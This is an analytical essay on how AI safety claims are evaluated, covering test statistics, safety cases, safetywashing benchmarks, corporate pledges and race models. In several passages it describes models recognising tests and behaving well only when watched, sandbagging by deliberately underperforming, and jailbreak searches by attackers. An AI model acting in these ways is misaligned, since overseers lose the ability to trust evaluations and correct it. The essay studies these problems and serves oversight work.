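If a model passes 3,000 tests without failing, the results support a claim that it fails no more than about once in a thousand times. A claim of one in a million needs about three million tests without a failure. If the model fails once in 3,000 tests, the results support only a claim that it fails no more than about 1.6 times in a thousand.

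Even a failure rate of one in a thousand can produce many failures because these models are used so heavily. If each of the contractors' 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models had carried a one-in-a-million chance of some failure, we would expect about 133 failures. That number would be tolerable for rude answers but not for working instructions for a weapon.

The limits people propose for catastrophic risk are far too low to test directly. An illustrative safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer can't run ten million years of trials, so it has to break the catastrophe into steps, measure what it can and rely on judgement for the rest. Goemans and colleagues therefore prefer to state the limit in words, because a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can deliver.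 Numbers still seem useful to me when readers can see which inputs are measured and which are guesses, because they can then change the guesses.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. The 3,000 tests might be 100 scenarios, each reworded 30 times. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the tester effectively has 100 tests, and the limit is 3% rather than 0.1%.

The rule also assumes that failures happen by chance, but attackers search for them. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and a program can easily make that many. For deliberate misuse, the number of hours a skilled red team needs to find a working jailbreak is therefore better evidence than a pass rate.

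### When tests do not resemble use

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. One reason to doubt this is that models can recognise tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

The 3/n rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost this way. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on its unobserved behaviour. In practice the tester does not know what percentage of tests the model recognises, so even the corrected limit is a guess.

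A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 apparently did in the software package incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. A model that behaves well in settings it believes are real can still cause harm if it makes this mistake.

The evidence still has some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. When a model recognizes that it is being tested, claims about what it tends to do suffer most. Claims about its ability suffer only if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They also expected that training a model on correct solutions would usually reveal an ability it was hiding, though this can fail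 if the example solutions are poor.

Testers may more often miss an ability because they haven't tried hard enough to find it. A model that fails a task with a simple prompt may succeed with a better prompt, a web browser, or software that lets it plan and retry. Testers have limited time to find such improvements, while users can keep looking for as long as the model is available. One remedy is to leave a safety margin for later improvements. The illustrative case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer has to write a new case.

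Training can also fit a model to the specific tests used to evaluate it. Suppose a model fails 40 of 3,000 tests, and the developer trains it on those failures and runs the same tests again. If the model now passes them all, the training has fixed the 40 known failures, but the 3/n rule no longer applies because the developer used the tests to shape the model. To get the same bound, the developer would need 3,000 new tests. The same problem is harder to notice when test questions, or close variants of them, end up in the training data.

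### One published case up close

The published templates are mostly about hypothetical models. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) may be the closest a developer has come to a full safety case. It sets out numbered claims and sub-claims and lists its own limitations. Its section on misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies the developer did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to show up across most situations without Anthropic knowing about it.

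Anthropic supports this with four sub-claims. Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely, and experiments in which its researchers designed training processes adversarially suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic also claims that the particular training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and that it is unlikely given the results of the company's alignment assessment.

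Each sub-claim is weaker than the conclusion, so a lot depends on how they combine. Suppose, for illustration, that the first leaves a 20% chance of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each of the other three cuts the odds by a factor of four. If they are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, or about 0.4%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if the other three share a weakness that makes them together count as only one piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

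The alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models plausibly share a weakness. The assessment depends on tests that the models might recognise, and the experience is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in those earlier models. To its credit, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

An instance of Mythos 5 checked the draft for Anthropic in 24 minutes, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, and found this section honest and broadly faithful to Anthropic's internal views. It objected that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported, because a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed to exclude a collection of alignment research. If the models were trained on that research, they may recognise the tests more easily, having been trained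 on descriptions of them.

The part on chemical and biological weapons relies on safeguards, so the missing filters on the contractor platforms undermined it. A case built like the one by Clymer and colleagues requires the safeguards in use to be at least as strong as those the red team faced, and to stay in place. The contractor platforms met neither condition for eleven months.

Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, for its later search of the transcripts. According to Clubic, Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 exchanges, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-team transcripts, and found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how many dangerous exchanges Sonnet 5 missed, which staff cannot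 learn by reading the flagged ones. Anthropic rightly concluded that other problems of this kind, still unknown to it, had become more likely, since one failed assumption in a safety case should lower confidence in similar ones.

A safety case also covers only the risks its author includes. Zvi found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the report's core threats. A reader could accept every claim in the report and still know little about that danger. Outside reviewers have also questioned the reasoning. METR found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's later finding on chemical and biological risk rests largely on subjective evidence, and asks for a third party to verify the key claims.

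### The lesson of the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case was produced. The defence ministry outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers for several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed off the supposedly complete case during a slide presentation, although it left 40% of the risks unresolved or without proper mitigation, including the one that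 destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general tended to be self-fulfilling, because the people who wrote them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes the same criticism of the method itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for a conclusion already reached and overlook evidence against it. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, a former regulator of offshore oil and gas, accepts the point about bias but finds no support for her statement that offshore oil production had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. He also agrees that there are few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work, partly because major disasters are rare.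 So the Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often safety cases fail or whether another method would do better.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible objection, but dismiss the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. That idea is closer to the truth for AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI researchers for mostly treating the safety case as a justification for releasing a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. An AI developer could likewise start its safety case before training, for instance by deciding what to leave out of the training data. By the time a model is finished, the developer has already spent money on it and wants to conclude that it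 is safe.

Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable. He proposed calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Writing a case in-house means that its writers know the system, but AI developers already do this, and they have an interest in concluding that their systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" to mean a separate argument that the system is dangerous, which evaluators would review alongside the safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that defence authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases. I think they are worth trying anyway, because the Nimrod's crews would have had many dangers to report in one.

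Wilkinson's remedy is a regulator with the skill and standing to challenge what companies submit. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, wants the people who write a safety case to challenge it first. Each time they break a claim into narrower ones, they have to list the serious ways it could be wrong, then respond to each by rebutting it, changing the system, adding evidence or arranging to monitor for the problem. An independent reviewer then examines the result. In his example of a medical pump, this exercise reveals that the hazard log omitted allergic reactions, a known hazard of earlier pumps.

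## How can outsiders tell real safety work from publicity?

Most people will never read a safety case. They hear about AI safety through shorter announcements that a developer has formed a research team, improved a score or promised to spend more. Some describe work that makes models safer. Others are safetywashing, which means presenting capability work or publicity as progress on safety. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", a company's attempt to look kinder to the environment than it is.

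Greenwashing is usually easier to expose than misleading claims about AI safety. A commenter on the forum post *Beware safety washing* pointed out that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a developer has taken the wrong one.

### Work that reduces risk and sells the product

Training a model to follow instructions more closely reduces one kind of risk. For example, a user who asks it to tidy a folder is less likely to lose files. The training also makes the model a better product, and more useful to any criminal who gets past its safeguards. Researchers usually call such work alignment, and they disagree about whether it counts as safety research.

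*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against counting alignment research as safety work. Those in favor say that a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal could do great damage, much as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he asked for. They distinguish what a model can do from how easily people can direct it. They argue that a model's skills may carry over to new situations when its intended goals do not, and that greater skill would then make it more dangerous.

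Opponents reply that people prefer clever answers, so training a model to please them largely means making it cleverer. In practice, these preferences are about tasks such as writing code and summarising documents, so it is hard to tell alignment apart from making a product that customers want. People can also prefer things that are bad for them, such as addictive apps.

Safety work that helps sell a product can still reduce risk, and it would be odd to disqualify it for being profitable. But a company would do this work for the money anyway, so outsiders can learn little from it about how much the company would spend on safety work that doesn't help sales.

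### Measuring the overlap with capability

Ren and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thought verbal arguments could not settle this question, so they tried to answer it with measurements. They tabulated the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general capability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The table had a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and they rescaled every column to have the same average and spread.

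They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights for the 12 tests that spread the models out as much as possible. If Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled result of model i on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test, then:

capability score of model i = Bᵢ₁w₁ + Bᵢ₂w₂ + … + Bᵢ,₁₂w₁₂

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

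For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability. The Spearman correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour in these results:

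| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
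| Not seeking power or causing harm in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its score on these simply by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

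Sometimes the overlap comes from the way testers calculate a score. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, adds an error for poor calibration to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. But the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the 70% model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the 90% model, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

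A benchmark can still be relevant to safety when its scores correlate highly with general capability, because more capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. But the correlation undermines a developer's claim to have made a special effort on safety, since the improvement would have come with the next model anyway. A rising score also does not mean that overall risk is falling, because the same growth in capability brings more knowledge of weapons.

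Correlations across models also provide little evidence about a new training method tested on one fixed model. If the method improves the model's TruthfulQA score without improving its general capability, that is progress on whatever TruthfulQA measures. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but think researchers' norms about proper use are too weak to last. The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that test for bias, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure.

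### What later studies found

The 2024 models are long out of date, and later studies support the general worry more than any particular correlation. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between safety and general capability. It is therefore possible to build safety tests on which bigger models don't score higher simply because they are bigger.

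A benchmark can have other faults, however. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell dangerous records of agent behaviour from harmless ones. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

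The benchmarks also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that tries and fails can look safe. A developer with several such scores can publish the most flattering one.

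Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about all these correlations. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Rankings on ethics and bias benchmarks resembled rankings on capability benchmarks more than they resembled one another. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result developers report with a new commercial model, tracked reasoning more closely than other measures of bias. One BBQ question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may wrongly pick the man either because it is biased or because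 it reasons badly.

Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they refuse harmless ones fared better. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so a developer that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests may have made the model refuse harmless ones too often.

These findings are relevant to OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Astra is also more capable, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from safety work. OpenAI could help clarify this by reporting how the measure varies with capability across its earlier models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues recommended something similar for all new safety evaluations.

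### Claims that are expensive to fake

Outsiders can also ask what a company gave up to make a claim. A claim is informative when a company that did not mean it would be unwilling to make the same sacrifice. Economists and political scientists call such a claim a costly signal.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is serious about safety. Almost any developer will publish a page of principles, say 95% of the serious ones and 90% of the others, so reading such a page should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 51%. Suppose also that 60% of serious developers would let an outside body hold up a release, but only 10% of the others would. Seeing a developer agree to this should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

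Spending on safety is evidence of sincerity only if it is a greater burden for an insincere developer than for a sincere one. Advertisements fail this test because a rich company can buy them whatever its intentions. Safety research is a better signal because a serious developer wants the results, while an insincere one gives up the computing power and gains only reputation.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways of making a signal costly. A company can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money into something at the start, such as testing facilities. It can take on costs that it must keep paying, such as continued verification. It can also make an investment that it may later recoup, for instance in models whose workings people can interpret. That possibility makes the investment easier to afford, so it is weaker evidence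 of sincerity.

The share of staff or computing power that a company gives to safety can indicate real commitment, because chips running safety experiments cannot serve customers at the same time. But the share depends on what the company counts as safety work. If training a model to follow instructions counts, a company can raise its share by reclassifying product staff as safety staff.

A delayed release is costly only if the model was ready to sell. A developer that is short of chips or still fixing bugs loses nothing by describing the delay as a precaution. Outsiders learn more if the developer announced beforehand what would make it delay a release.

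Forgone revenue can be easier to see because it involves a customer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. The company objected to possible uses in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Giving up the contract is good evidence that it meant those limits, although the refusal may also have won it customers and recruits. It is much weaker evidence about how Anthropic tests for biological risks or how well it can see what its customers do. When journalists later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system.

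The recent endorsements of a pause in AI development are so far little evidence of the companies' sincerity. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all supported the option, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. A sincere company might have good reasons for that condition, but an insincere one could accept it just as easily, because the endorsement requires nothing of the company until the others agree.

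### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort. The promise seemed expensive because compute, or computing power, is among a developer's scarcest resources.

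The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the following year, and doubled its use in each of the next three years. The promised 20 units would be about 1.3% of the 1,500 units it used over those four years.

Kahn's *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the team never got close to the promised amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn this, adding that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end. By the time the story appeared in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. OpenAI did not respond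 to Kahn's request for comment.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", so the evidence that the team got far less than 20% is fairly strong. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its literal promise. OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might count, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

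US senators asked about the pledge in a *Letter to OpenAI* released by Senator Schatz's office, including what percentage the company was giving to safety research if not 20%. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research" over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). That category is much broader than research on controlling superhuman systems, and could include work OpenAI's products need anyway.

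The pledge was a weak signal because OpenAI could use it to get good publicity and attract researchers in July 2023, but would provide the compute only gradually. Its leaders reviewed compute budgets every quarter. The main penalty for falling short was embarrassment, which would happen only if someone revealed the shortfall. Departing staff had to sign agreements that threatened their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI later said it had never enforced that threat and was changing the agreements, but some of Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing equity.

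### Grading companies from outside

Some organisations try to judge a company's whole record. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas:

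| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

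"Existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers said the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding.

One objection to such grades is that they reward documents over practice. A company that writes excellent policies and ignores them could score higher than a careful company that publishes little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. Anthropic also earned a C+ in the previous edition, from winter 2025. At the time, its biological-weapons filters were not running on its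 contractor platforms, and reviewers could not have known this.

Some indicators have little to do with practice. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are collections of safety benchmarks, which may have the faults described above.

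It is reasonable for the index to count written policies, because outsiders can hold a company to them. A careful company can easily describe much of its work, so silence is some evidence that a company isn't careful, though weaker evidence where secrecy protects security. The reviewers also look beyond policies. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking.

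The grades are therefore more useful for finding companies that have published almost nothing than for ranking those that have published a lot. The difference between Anthropic's 2.66 and OpenAI's 2.28 should not carry much weight, especially because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

How well companies score against their own promises depends on how they worded them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, which promised to make products safe before release, secure their systems and earn the public's trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines their record and sets out the terms. The first seven companies made their promises only for models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so a company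 could release a slightly weaker model without the promised tests and without breaking its promise. The White House changed the definition when eight more companies signed in September 2023. Anyone scoring the companies must first decide which models the promises covered.

### Five questions for any announcement

A reader who comes across a new safety announcement can ask:

1. Did the company fix the promise or the standard in advance? If it chose a test after seeing the results, passing means little.
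2. Was it costly, in a way that would put off a company that did not mean it?
3. Is it specific enough to break? A percentage needs a total, a period and a list of what counts.
4. Can outsiders check it without waiting for a leak?
5. Is it more than the company would have done anyway, to please customers, obey the law or cope with a shortage of chips?

OpenAI's 20% pledge did well on the first question and looked good on the second, but failed the third and fourth. In a stronger version, OpenAI would have promised a stated number of chip-hours each quarter for named kinds of research, had an outside accountant publish the amount used, and agreed to release no new model while it was behind. The fifth question would still have been hard to answer, because only OpenAI could know how much of that research it would have paid for without the pledge.

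## Why might competition lead developers to cut safety?

OpenAI's 20% pledge would have been easier to keep if its rivals had made the same one. A company that uses a fifth of its computing power for safety may fall behind one that uses almost none. Economists and other researchers have built mathematical models of this pressure. They are too simple to predict what a particular company will do, but they help show what the outcome depends on.

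### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that many later ones build on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

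A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. By overtaking, it gets a payoff of about s − d, the chance that its AI works. By letting the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes only if:

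s − d > (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s > d/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or complete safety if d is larger than e. If it took any more care, the trailing team would cut its own safety to get ahead. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1.

The overall chance of disaster depends on how large the lead is likely to be. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, small leads are more common than large ones, and a lead of d has probability density 2(1 − d). The chance of disaster is 1 − d/e when the lead is smaller than e, and zero when it is larger. Averaging over all possible leads gives:

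chance of disaster = ∫₀ᵉ (1 − d/e) × 2(1 − d) dd = e − e²/3

This is 2/3 when e = 1 and 5/12 (about 42%) when e = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for any number of teams gives the same figures.

The more capable team wins in every case, and it would still have won, without any risk, if both teams had chosen complete safety. All the risk comes from the leader's need to keep the other team from overtaking it.

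### More rivals, more enmity, more information

In this model, greater enmity between teams usually makes the race more dangerous and never makes it safer. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer in capability. At full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 2/3 with two teams to 5/6 with five.

The effect of information is less obvious. Let µ be the top of the range of capabilities, which was 1 in the example above. When µ is larger, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

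| Range of capabilities (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Without that knowledge, a team cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. The cut probably would not, and it would make the team's AI more dangerous if the team won. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, since a team with a clear lead then learns that it can be careful and still expect to win.

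Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The finding about information weakens the case for developers disclosing more, but it may not hold outside Armstrong's model. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early and uncertain stages of development. It also warns against relying heavily on any single model, including the one it summarizes. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, and this assumption matters a great deal.

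### When safety research only buys speed

Competition can cancel the benefit of better safety research, as Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Suppose developers accept a 10% risk to reach a certain level of performance, and a breakthrough halves the risk at every level. They could keep the same performance and face a 5% risk. But if each is trying to outdo its rivals, they may all increase performance until the risk is back at 10%. Economists call this risk compensation.

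A safety breakthrough reduces risk if developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because they cannot trade the extra safety for more performance. A modest advance in safety may therefore help most when developers are reckless. If they are already somewhat careful, only a large advance is sure to help.

Safety research might even increase the risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. With enmity set at 0.3, both states deploy at full power throughout if each such deployment carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above 17%, the state that is behind may wait, and above about 20%, the leader may wait as well. An improvement that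 cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore tempt both states to deploy at once and raise the total risk. Once the risk is below 17%, further improvements only make the states safer, because both are already deploying at full power.

Competition probably seldom turns a safety advance into a net increase in risk. Modeling Cooperation built a related model and found that this happens only under restrictive assumptions, which it thinks are unlikely to hold in practice. Competition seems more likely to offset part of the benefit.

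Safety research can also make it easier for competing developers to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that face no danger as long as their capabilities stay below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. The faster the threshold rises, the less growth a company gives up by staying at it. The effect of a safety advance therefore depends largely on whether developers treat it as raising a limit they intend to respect or as a chance to go faster at the same risk.

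### Who cuts corners?

In Armstrong's model, a race is most dangerous when it is close. Stafford and colleagues find that this depends on the competitor that is behind. If that competitor has little chance of winning, or does not much mind losing, it waits, and the race becomes riskier when it catches up. If it hates to lose and has a decent chance of winning with technology it barely understands, it gambles on that technology. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could then get the same performance more safely.

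*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Careless developers move s times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability p. When the final prize is large and close, two comparisons matter.

If everyone is careless, developers collect the prize s times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − p. As a group, they do better than they would if everyone were careful when s(1 − p) > 1, which means p < 1 − 1/s.

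An individual developer has to consider whom it might meet. Suppose its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer shares the prize with a careful rival and gets nothing against a careless one. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival and shares it with a careless one, so care pays better only if:

1/2 > s(1 − p) × (1 + 1/2), which rearranges to p > 1 − 1/(3s)

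If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this range, because developers are already careful above 78%, and regulation would sacrifice benefits below 33%. When the prize is far off, steady income along the way matters more, and careful strategies do much better. The researchers argue that some risk-taking may even deserve encouragement in that case.

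These limits should not guide policy on catastrophic risks, because the calculation counts only the developers' own gains and losses. The results still hold when a disaster hurts the other developers in the race, but the model leaves out harm to everyone else. People outside the industry would not accept a 30% chance of a pandemic so that developers could get their prize sooner.

Experimental evidence on how people behave in such games is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%,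 but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

In further analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was fairly robust. The effect of race position was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on what else the researchers included in the analysis. The experiment suggests that fear of a rival can matter more than the size of the risk, but confirming this would require a new test with a prediction made beforehand.

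### One winner, slower safety and shared harm

Three assumptions in Armstrong's model are each partly wrong for frontier developers: that one team takes the whole prize, that safety precautions slow a team down, and that a disaster harms everyone.

Several companies currently sell similar models, and none has won permanently. But competition can push them to race even if there will be no final winner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's, and both still race when the danger is low. A large prize for the leader strengthens the incentive to race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once a market has more than a critical number of firms, they race to build human-level AI even though each expects to lose by achieving it.

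Some safety work also improves the product, so safety does not always slow developers down. Models of a race between developers apply best to precautions that customers do not reward, such as a long period of testing before release.

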